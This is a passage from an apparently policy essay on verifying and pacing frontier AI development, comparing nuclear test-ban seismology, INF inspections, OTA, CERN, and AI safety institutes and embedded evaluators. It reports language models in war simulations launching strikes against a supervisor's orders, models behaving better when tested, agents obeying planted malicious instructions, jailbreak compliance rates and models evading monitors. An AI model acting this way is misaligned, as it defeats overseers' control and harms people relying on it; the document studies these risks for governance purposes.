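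Governments nominated the members, who were mostly seismologists and came from both Cold War blocs and from neutral countries. Their task was to design a worldwide system for exchanging seismic data. The conference did not let them judge whether the system would be good enough to verify a ban, which probably helped them keep working through the worst years of the early 1980s. The Group also had unusual continuity. The Norwegian seismologist Frode Ringdal was its scientific secretary from beginning to end, as he, Mykkeltveit and Kværna recount in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban*.

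The Group ran three large trials, and each one changed the design.

| Trial | What countries sent | How the data travelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Readings that analysts took by hand from their own recordings | Telex messages to several data centres |
| 1991 | The recordings themselves, as well as readings | Computer links to four experimental data centres |
| From 1995 | Continuous recordings from the main stations, and others on request | Modern links to a single data centre |

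Thirty-seven countries took part in an exchange of readings in 1984. Each country had to trust whoever had made the readings it received, because it could not see the original recordings. The Soviet Union agreed to exchange full recordings only in 1986, under Mikhail Gorbachev, and that political decision made the next technical step possible.

In the second trial, 34 countries took part from 22 April to 9 June 1991. According to the Group's report to the Conference on Disarmament, its main purpose was to test how quickly participants could extract the data, send them to the centres, process them and return the results. Afterwards the Group proposed a single centre to replace the several equal ones, which had to reconcile their findings. The third trial reached full scale on 1 January 1995. Over its first eighteen months, the network could reliably detect events of about magnitude 3.5 in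 at least some regions. A one-kiloton explosion in hard rock usually registers at around magnitude 4.

In August 1996 the Group told the Conference on Disarmament that the trial had confirmed its design of one data centre, about 50 primary stations and 100 to 150 auxiliary ones. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted the next month, provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations. This close match is strong evidence that the scientists' work shaped the treaty.

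The treaty's other monitoring methods, which detect radioactive material and the sound of explosions in the air and the ocean, offer a rough comparison because no group had spent twenty years on them. NORSAR, the Norwegian seismic institute that Ringdal directed, judged in 1996 that seismic monitoring was the most developed of the four technologies, largely because of the Group. Ringdal had an interest in saying so, and seismology had a head start, so the Group may not deserve all the credit.

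Participants did not need to trust each other much at first. The United States had paid for NORSAR's large array of detectors to detect Soviet tests, and wanted to know which of its own tests the Soviet Union might miss. The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) writes that the array had registered every test when researchers could finally compare its recordings with American and Soviet test records. According to the Conference on Disarmament, by the third trial experts from Russia, Israel, Pakistan and Ukraine were attending the same session, where delegates presented 44 documents on their national research.

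### What the seismologists could not do

The Group could not make governments want a test ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opened talks on a ban in 1977, the year after the Group began work, but the talks stopped in 1980. The nuclear powers carried out several hundred more tests while the seismologists refined their network. Serious negotiations started only in 1994, after the Cold War, and took less than three years, partly because the diplomats already had a tested monitoring system to write into the treaty.

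Seismology also could not settle how much monitoring was enough. A country might hide a small test by muffling the explosion in a large underground cavity. Scientists can estimate how large an explosion could escape detection, but that doesn't show whether such a test would bring a significant military advantage. Opponents raised this question in the US Senate, which rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 1999. The treaty cannot enter into force until all 44 states that it names have ratified it. Those states include the United States and China, which have signed but not ratified it, and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. UNIDIR's *Unfinished Business* attributes the delay to political and institutional obstacles. The monitoring stations already work well enough to have detected North Korea's tests.

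Arms control specialists have tried to repeat the Group's success with a similar body on nuclear disarmament verification. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2019) described four regional consultations by VERTIC, a British verification non-profit, about the idea. According to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, Brazil and Norway were still developing a proposal for such a group in June 2024. Creating a group for AI verification could also take years, and a government that wants verification ready in time would need to allow for that.

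### What inspectors could check in AI

In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI development. *Preparing for Automated AI R&D* (Institute for Progress, 2026) examines that request and describes what verification could look like. The institute is an American think tank that generally favours faster innovation, so it is not an obvious supporter of a slowdown.

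For verification, the closest AI equivalent to a missile is the specialised chip. Frontier training takes thousands of these chips, and few factories can make them. *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* (Lifflander, 2012) describes how thirty Soviet inspectors moved to Utah in June 1988 to watch the gates of a plant that had made banned American missiles, while Americans watched a plant near the Urals. Inspectors could count new AI chips in much the same way, but they would still have to find chips already sold, including any that were smuggled.

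A count of chips also limits how much training a developer could have done. The number of calculations in a training run is

chips × calculations per chip per second × share of capacity used × seconds

A cluster of 10,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ calculations per second, would do about 10²⁵ calculations in 30 days at 40 per cent of capacity. European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An inspector who knew the number of chips and the dates could therefore rule out a much larger run without seeing any code.

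It is harder to establish whether the chips were training a model or only running an existing one for customers. The Institute for Progress describes four kinds of method.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Meters in data centres | Training makes thousands of chips draw power in step, while serving customers usually draws less and more evenly | An operator could disguise the pattern or tamper with the meter |
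| Features inside chips | A chip securely reports what kind of code it is running | Current chips do this only in a limited way |
| Spot checks | An automatic system repeats a small sample of recorded work and compares the results | It covers only work that the operator has recorded |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system examines secret files, reports only whether the operator broke the agreement, and then loses its memory | The operator might plant text that manipulates it |

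Spot checks could be quite powerful against large runs. Suppose that a banned run fills k blocks of recorded work, that inspectors repeat a random fraction f of all blocks, and that repeating a banned block always exposes it. The chance of catching the run is

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If inspectors repeat 1 per cent of the work, they catch a run of 20 blocks 18 per cent of the time and one of 300 blocks 95 per cent of the time. The chance reaches 50 per cent, the detection rate that made a penalty effective in the earlier two-developer game, at about 69 blocks. Inspectors would have to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips. As with the missiles, scientists would have to measure how much results vary when developers report them honestly, and negotiators would have to agree on what happens when a result falls outside that range.

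A developer might also have to prove that the model it uses is the one that passed a declared safety test. It could publish a hash, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the model's file but doesn't let a rival reconstruct the model. The tester and the data centre would each compute the hash and compare results. Someone would still have to confirm that the data centre hashed the model it was running, which again requires secure chips. A match also wouldn't show that the test measured the right thing.

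Inspectors cannot rely on most of these verification methods in 2026. Early evidence suggests that they may easily be able to tell training from ordinary use by power draw if nobody tries to disguise it, but nobody knows whether this would work against a determined cheat. Cryptographic proofs could in theory show that a particular model produced a particular answer without revealing anything else, but they slow the computation far too much. Some promises may be impossible to verify. The Institute for Progress gives the example of an agreement to allow a certain kind of training only if its purpose is to make models safer.

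Governments could still do a lot without new technology, since a country can enforce limits on its own companies by threatening legal action. But the institute thinks an international agreement would currently require large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. It warns that without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing. Verification research therefore affects both what kind of slowdown governments can choose and whether they can trust it.

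### Building the tools

The Institute for Progress counts barely 50 people in the world working on technical AI verification, and calls that count optimistic. It proposes an AI Verification Consortium, which the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would lead together with industry. The consortium would decide what to verify and by when, pay technical teams and advise diplomats. It would also set up shared hardware for experiments, since a single rack of the newest chips can cost over $3 million and an ideal test cluster might cost tens of millions. Later it would coordinate a pilot data centre that outsiders could fully verify.

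The most original proposal is a contest in which teams try to cheat on mock agreements. Each team would get a small cluster of chips and sign agreements with the others, such as a promise to run models but not train them. Teams would win prizes for breaking an agreement undetected or for proving that another team had broken one. The contest would improve on the seismologists' trials by including participants who were trying to cheat, since those trials mostly tested whether cooperative countries could make a system work. The institute admits that no contest could match what a leading intelligence service would do to evade a real treaty.

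Verifying known data centres is of little use if a country has secret ones. The Institute for Progress therefore wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign chips through satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, informants and supply-chain records. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty relied on similar satellite monitoring, and the tracking could start without anyone's consent.

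The plan's weakest point is that the United States would develop the tools first, while discussing them with China. The institute acknowledges that American government involvement might make other countries trust the tools less, but decides that speed matters more. The same document recommends tighter controls on chip exports to prolong the American lead. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that a chip that reports on its own use would help enforce those controls. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia, the leading chip designer, over alleged tracking and shutdown functions in a chip sold to China. Nvidia denied building in such functions.

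The INF inspectors avoided a similar problem because Soviet escorts watched them take the benchmark readings and confirmed the results. Chinese engineers would probably need a comparable chance to take a meter apart, try to fool it and build their own version. This would take some time, but an agreement can't rely on a tool that only one side trusts. The institute does recommend that the two governments discuss which technologies they would use in their official dialogue, and that countries with national AI institutes, including China, work on verification together.

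### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, argue that AI researchers and arms control experts should work together. They presented the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, whose audience rarely hears from arms control experts. Both work at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, but the views in the paper are their own.

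Fujimoto and Benz limit their argument to military AI. They write that arms control has reduced catastrophic risks before by letting adversaries limit the weapons that made both of them less safe. But arms control experts don't yet have precise definitions of the new dangers or instruments to detect them. AI researchers would have to supply these, so the two groups need a shared research programme. Fujimoto and Benz want it to develop verification tools, study how adversaries' AI systems can cooperate, and find ways to notice when people are gradually losing control of military decisions. Until governments are ready for binding limits, they suggest measures that build confidence through openness.

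They draw on simulated crises in which language models acted as national leaders. In one experiment, all five models escalated the conflict to some degree, and a few runs ended in nuclear strikes. In a later experiment with twelve models, some launched strikes against a supervisor's orders. Those models are now old, and a role-playing exercise is a poor guide to how a military would use AI. But inspectors still have no way to prove that a given model would not behave like this. Unlike a warhead, which emits the same neutrons whether or not anyone is measuring, a model may behave better when it detects a test.

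Fujimoto and Benz list three differences between AI and nuclear weapons, which they take from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. The first is that private companies lead AI development. In the INF inspections, the government that signed the treaty owned the missile and could order a soldier to open the canister. An AI developer has trade secrets to protect from competitors as well as from foreign governments. This is a serious difficulty, but the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is a precedent for overcoming it. The convention subjects private chemical plants to international inspection, and chemical companies hosted trial inspections while diplomats were still negotiating it.

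AI models are also digital, so nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of one, whereas an inspector can watch a crew destroy a missile. Verification should therefore work better for future training than for existing models. Fujimoto and Benz add that advances in AI occur in small laboratories and computing clusters. This is true of many ideas but much less true of frontier training, which uses enormous, visible data centres.

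Rapid change may be the hardest difference to deal with. Nuclear inspectors count in "significant quantities", such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Kamel (2024), in *The Prospects and Limitations of the Nuclear-AI Analogy*, points out that an equivalent amount of computing power would keep changing, because better algorithms need less of it to get the same result. The Institute for Progress thinks training efficiency may be rising at least tenfold a year. At that rate, if 10,000 chips took 30 days to reach a capability, as in the earlier example, a year later they would take only three. A fixed limit would soon miss the systems it was meant to cover, so a treaty would need a way to revise it, something like the Montreal Protocol's adjustments.

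The Biological Weapons Convention may be a closer match for an AI agreement than the nuclear treaties are, which is discouraging because governments have never agreed on how to verify compliance with it. Fujimoto and Benz blame the number of public and private actors, the spread of research skills around the world and the fact that most of the research has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. However, inspectors can count advanced chips, which are scarce, and biology has no equivalent.

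Their own proposal would limit computing power only for military AI, leaving civilian innovation free. They suspect that computing power predicts danger better in military systems than in general ones, but present this as a hypothesis to test. The limit might also be unusually hard to verify, because the same chips and often the same models serve military and civilian purposes. Measuring power use can't show whether a model is for hospital schedules or for planning air strikes.

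The title's claim that AI researchers must help lead goes somewhat further than the historical evidence. The missile and seismic cases show that scientists had to be involved early and that their work was useless until diplomats gave it a purpose, but they don't show which group should lead. If AI researchers chose what to measure, a programme might produce excellent measurements of things no government wants to limit.

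### A shared laboratory

Experts on verification could meet a few times a year and do most of the work at home, as the seismologists did. A more ambitious option is to put researchers from many countries in one laboratory. The usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European governments founded in 1954.

CERN's members share accelerators that none of them would build alone, as well as the data and the credit. They also wanted to keep talented physicists from leaving for the United States. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. Two separate teams used the same accelerator, with detectors of different designs, to look for the Higgs boson. Each found it in 2012, which made the discovery much more convincing. Safety researchers would benefit from the same kind of independent confirmation.

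CERN can be open partly because companies don't lose customers when competitors learn its results, such as the mass of the Higgs boson. Politics can still disrupt pure physics, as when CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in 2024 because of the war in Ukraine. ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is politically closer to what AI would need, since the United States, China and Russia are all members. But it is many years late, partly because its members insisted on building components at home.

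*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed an AI Safety Project that would recruit top researchers to work on making AI reliable and hard to misuse. It would have large amounts of computing power, its own engineers and agreements with leading developers for access to their models. Unlike CERN, it would not have to belong to governments. Ho and colleagues expected cautious governments, AI companies and civil society groups to start it, and membership to broaden later so that more countries would accept the results.

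Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a researcher with close access to a model might copy it, or learn enough to build a similar one, so companies may refuse to grant access. They answer that much research needs less than full access. Outsiders can develop tests by sending a model questions and reading its answers. To study a model's internal workings they need the model itself, but an older one may do. This answer is stronger now than in 2023 because anyone can download capable models, which the Institute for Progress estimates are about eight months behind the frontier. It is weakest for dangers that appear first in the newest systems, such as the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

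The other objection is that a shared laboratory might draw safety researchers away from the companies that need them most. Researchers who work alongside developers understand the systems better and can object to a bad decision before it takes effect. Ho and colleagues suggest joint appointments, which could let researchers keep their posts at companies. The objection seems less serious for verification, which needs chip designers, cryptographers and former weapons inspectors, few of whom now work on safety at AI companies.

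A safety laboratory would not necessarily slow a race between states. In their comparison of institutions, Ho and colleagues say safety research might help ensure safe development but would not manage geopolitical risks. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives slightly more reason for hope, since faster safety research makes pacing possible at lower levels of risk. A laboratory that also developed verification tools would have a more direct effect, because states could use its results in an agreement.

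Kamel reports another design that a UN advisory body called a "distributed-CERN", a network of laboratories in different countries instead of one site. It would be quicker to set up and would let each country keep its most sensitive work at home. But it would lose some of what makes CERN useful, since people who only exchange results have fewer chances to see how a colleague reached them.

### A shared research agenda

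Researchers can agree on what to study without working at the same institution. In April 2025, more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore and drew up the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. The group included staff of leading American AI companies and academics from the United States and China. Most were technical researchers, though policy researchers such as Xue Lan also contributed.

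The document divides safety research into assessing a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and keeping control of them after release. It also identifies research that competitors could share out of self-interest, because an accident at one company would hurt the others and the results would not help anyone build a stronger model. Verification fits that description well. A better power meter, for example, doesn't make anyone's model more capable, and it is more useful if rivals also accept its readings.

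However, the Singapore Consensus came with no budget, laboratory or duty to report progress. The Group of Scientific Experts had a mandate from governments, a permanent secretary and a series of trials that showed what still didn't work. A funder could supply some of this for one item on the Singapore list, for instance by paying American and Chinese teams to attack the same meter and publish any methods that produced false readings. The teams would need permission from both governments to exchange the hardware, which export controls might well prevent.

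## Government institutes and outside evaluators

A government can employ AI scientists and policy staff in the same organisation and give them a budget and a duty to report. How much difference this makes depends on who sets the question, who runs the test, who interprets the result and who can act on it. When a company tests its own model, its managers control all four. Moving the test to a public institute changes little if the company still chooses which model the institute sees, or if nobody has to respond to the findings.

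### The Office of Technology Assessment

In 1972 the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to get its own advice on science and technology, because most experts on contested projects such as missile defence and supersonic airliners worked for the administration that was promoting them.

Twelve members of Congress sat on the Office's board, half from each chamber and half from each party. They appointed the director, approved the studies and authorised their release. Committee chairs requested most of the studies and could act on the findings.

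The permanent staff of about 140 included engineers, physicists, lawyers and economists, who worked on studies together. Each study had an outside advisory panel that deliberately included companies and campaigners who disagreed. Panel members criticised drafts and pointed out missing evidence, but the staff were responsible for the text, so the panel didn't have to agree on it. This avoided the UN panel's difficulty in finding claims that forty people could all accept.

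A report usually gave Congress several options and the likely consequences of each without recommending one, so a committee could use the analysis without accepting anyone's politics. A report on automated AI research might have compared a slowdown starting at a reading of 55 per cent with one starting at 70, and explained what each would cost and which laws it would need.

The Office could influence laws even though it had no power to make them. In 1983 it reported little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so. The Office could also withstand pressure from the government. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter wrote in a paper for the Office that a near-perfect defence against Soviet missiles was too remote a prospect to base policy on. The Pentagon asked the Office to withdraw the paper, but the Office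 had other specialists review it and then stood by it.

### How Congress closed it

In November 1994 the Republicans won both chambers of Congress after promising to cut Congress's own budget. The Office of Technology Assessment cost about $22 million a year, and critics said that its reports duplicated other work and came too late, since a full study could take two years. Amo Houghton, a Republican on its board, led a campaign to save it, and the House voted narrowly to keep it on a smaller budget. The Senate would not agree, and the Office closed in September 1995. Congress stopped funding it but never repealed the law that created it.

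The balanced board had given the Office some defenders in both parties, which probably helped it through the missile defence dispute. But the board had only twelve members, and most of the other 523 members of Congress did not need the Office. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the Office stayed neutral because it served committees whose members had rival interests, any of whom could harm it. The Office had fewer enemies because it was neutral, but for the same reason neither party depended on it to win arguments.

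A new majority in Congress looking for savings could defund an AI institute designed like the Office of Technology Assessment, even if lawmakers had no objection to its findings. Funding the institute for several years at a time would help, but making other people's work depend on it would help more. The ozone treaty gives its expert panels a fixed place in reviews and exemptions, whereas Congress could pass any law without consulting the Office.

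### The British and American institutes

Britain set up its AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the government's science and technology department, and in 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Several of its senior scientists came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute also put a policy researcher, Jade Leung, in charge of technical work as its chief technology officer. She had researched AI governance at Oxford and then worked on it at OpenAI.

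The US institute opened in February 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a non-regulatory agency in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. Neither institute has the legal power to demand a model or stop its release. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) reported that the first American agreements promised access before and after release but were not legally binding. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that in June 2026 President Trump ordered a system of government scrutiny before release, which is also voluntary.

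Outside evaluators may have only a short time to test a model before its release. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, lists the outside tests of one developer's models in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of its comparison of AI companies. CAISI and the British institute both tested the models' abilities in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, and how well the safeguards worked. The longest continuous access any outside evaluator had was between two and three weeks.

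A few hundred test runs are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 1,000 runs. Evaluators who ran it 300 times would have about a three in four chance of missing the behaviour, and they would need about 3,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. A million runs by customers would produce it about 1,000 times. These figures assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as it does in use. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, doubts that researchers can conclude much from results beyond the settings in which they obtained them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Anka Reuel of Stanford University added that evaluations are less accurate for groups of agents than for a single model.

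The institutes are most effective when the company wants to fix what they find. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company as one of the first to sign voluntary agreements with both. In 2025 CAISI's engineers found that an attacker could combine two weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user, and take control of the session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, and it had every reason to, because the repair took little work and delayed nothing. A finding that meant holding back a model for six months would be a much harder test of the arrangement.

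### From a test to a policy

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, shows what can happen to a result when a government decides how to use it. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told CAISI to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and published the results that September.

The American models did better on almost every benchmark. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were on average twelve times as likely as those built on the American models to obey malicious instructions planted to divert them from a user's task. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, concluded that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

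The figures on safeguards are useful to anyone choosing a model. But the comparison was designed to test whether American models were better than Chinese ones, and an administration that wanted to win a race could use it to promote American products. It is hard to identify a decision that the evaluation changed, since several federal agencies and states had already banned DeepSeek from their devices.

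Officials could instead have used the evidence that DeepSeek was well behind to support a slower pace, since in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader with a large lead can take more precautions. CAISI's scientists could measure the lead, but they had no say in whether the government used it to be more cautious.

### The network of institutes

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the American and British institutes had already dropped from their own names, and describes the members' work fairly accurately.

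The institutes mostly run the same tests in different countries and compare the results. In a joint exercise in 2025, they tested whether AI agents would leak sensitive information, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks, in some cases in several languages. They found that details of the set-up, such as how many attempts an agent gets, could change the result. The seismologists' trials were similar. A treaty with a capability threshold would need this kind of joint testing, because two countries that measure the same model differently could disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold.

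The network can help allies agree on a method, but China is not a member, so the network can't yet give the American and Chinese governments a result that both helped produce.

### The American block on British tests

In late September 2026 the US government asked American developers to stop giving Britain's institute their models before release. According to the Russian newspaper Kommersant, the administration said that the developers were American and the United States should check their systems first. The companies did not object, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Claude Mythos 5.1, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*.

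The block lasted about two weeks. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed it, according to Reuters' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, who had lobbied for the change, confirmed the next day that the institute would have access again. Asked whether the change would last, he said a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

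Bloomberg, in NDTV Profit, describes the block as a requirement, while Reuters describes it as a request. The difference may have mattered little to the companies, because they knew from the June export controls on Anthropic's models what could follow if they refused a request.

The episode also gives reason to doubt that a testing institute in a third country could be a neutral judge between the United States and China. Britain has the best-funded institute of its kind, and its prime minister, Andy Burnham, offers the country as an "honest broker". But the institute can test an American model only while the US government allows it, and it would presumably need the Chinese government's permission to see a Chinese company's unreleased models.

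### Evaluators inside the companies

Dario Amodei's essay of 12 September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised the same day that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

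Embedded evaluators could ask questions that a visiting tester would not know to ask. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. That leaves the company to decide which claims to make. By contrast, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that embedded evaluators could observe a model during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to employees and check whether the company is keeping its safety commitments.

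The investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face shows why time inside a company matters. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research initially had two days at OpenAI. Later invitations brought the total to six days, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

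Anthropic has since gone further than OpenAI. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that METR had begun work with employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted text.

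On 16 November, OpenAI announced four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in models, published its own terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, published its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms for the other two, METR and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models.

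| Evaluator | Subject | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six people; no veto on publication |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of one risk report | Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to escape their developers' control | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects whom they may interview |
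| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it | One training run; a wider study of monitoring awaits agreement |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How good OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour are | Six weeks from early December; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training | OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

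OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

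Apollo's team can't publish what an employee tells them in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it independently. They can say that OpenAI refused to confirm something and explain how this limits their conclusions. Readers would then know that something was missing, but not how serious it was.

Mowshowitz makes a criticism that is more important in a race, that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Anthropic's managers would want to know this when deciding whether to wait. METR works inside both companies, so it could in principle reassure each about the other, but at OpenAI it has permission to study only one training run.

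These projects could still produce valuable science. Apollo's researchers will examine whether training rewards a model for subverting control and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. An evaluator with a few weeks' access to a finished model could not study its training. Transluce and OpenAI have also agreed that they intend to carry out a more complete assessment in early 2027.

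### The White House accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they follow human intentions, both in training and in use.
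- An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord connects the auditor's findings to people with authority over the company, a link that an evaluator who only publishes reports may lack. It also covers Google, Meta and xAI, which had not joined the September pledges. But it creates no new legal duties, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides no common government-appointed auditor or single testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree on the scope of the work, so an auditor could find that a company's controls work as intended even if they were designed to do little.

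At a meeting with the administration on 3 December, the accord's signatories agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim to" have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI already counts its four embedded assessments towards the accord.

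Deadlines make it easier to see which companies have done nothing. They would be more useful for slowing a race if companies also published what their auditors may examine, because rivals could then judge whether the audits were comparable.

### The scientists' proposal

Two weeks after the accord, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI systems capable of cyberattacks. Reuters' *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI* reports that the body would set containment standards for the whole industry and keep a registry of serious security incidents, which it would eventually make public. Developers would at first keep frontier models "air-gapped" (physically disconnected from outside networks) and under independent supervision.

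If a careful developer air-gaps its models while its rivals don't, its agents lose access to outside tools and online information, and its research probably slows. A common standard would impose the same delay on every developer, which company-by-company evaluation doesn't do. The registry would also provide the shared collection of incident reports that the UN panel lacks.

The proposal deals with containment, and it might slow development only as a side effect. A company with an excellent air gap could still train ever more capable models behind it. People who disagree about larger risks may support this narrow aim. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign the letter, and he attributes the recent incidents mainly to engineering failures. The letter also attributes some of them to "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices", as *Over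 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* reports. Someone who agreed with LeCun could still support better containment.

The signatories say voluntary commitments are not enough, and want developers to adopt strict containment now while governments work on formal oversight. The European Union's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told Reuters a few days earlier that the EU's AI Act was enough to deal with rogue systems.

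### Slowing a race without legal power

An evaluator without legal power can help companies that already want to slow down. In the assurance game, a developer holds back only if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2/3. An honest report from inside the rival might raise its estimate above that threshold. To provide such reports, METR or another evaluator would need similar access to both companies and permission to say whether each was keeping its word.

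The other game, where a lone racer gets 5, is much harder. Even if embedded evaluators discovered 90 per cent of broken promises, a generous assumption, the only penalty might be a critical report. Holding back becomes worthwhile only if the expected penalty is at least 1, so the report would have to reduce the company's payoff by about 1.1, slightly more than the extra gain from racing alone. Even that would work only if the company was certain its rival would hold back. A company might lose that much if customers and investors took the report seriously, but one that expected a decisive lead probably would not care.

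Evaluators would also partly improve the threshold calculation. If evaluators inside the company reduced the error from 5 points to 2, an agency that needed one month to act could wait until a reading of 73 per cent instead of 70. But if nobody can give the company a binding order, the delay has no upper limit, so no starting point is early enough.

At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board can halt the release of a model, under terms that the attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted when OpenAI restructured in 2025. Transluce will give the committee its complete findings, which could therefore lead to a halt without relying on publicity. But the committee is part of the organisation it oversees, and it would have to weigh a halt against what OpenAI might lose by waiting.

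According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators place permanent examiners in the largest banks. The comparison is fair for daily access, but METR can only publish its findings, while bank examiners work for an agency that can fine a bank or order it to change. Examiners also claim the right to read even legally privileged documents.

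Legal power is not enough either. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, and the Federal Reserve's review found that supervisors had been too slow to force the bank to act. The examiners had access and their agency had legal power, but they lacked a rule that turned a serious finding into an order by a certain date. Such a rule could require an AI company to stop training within a week of an evaluator's report that a model has evaded its monitors, and let it resume when the evaluator is satisfied with the repair.

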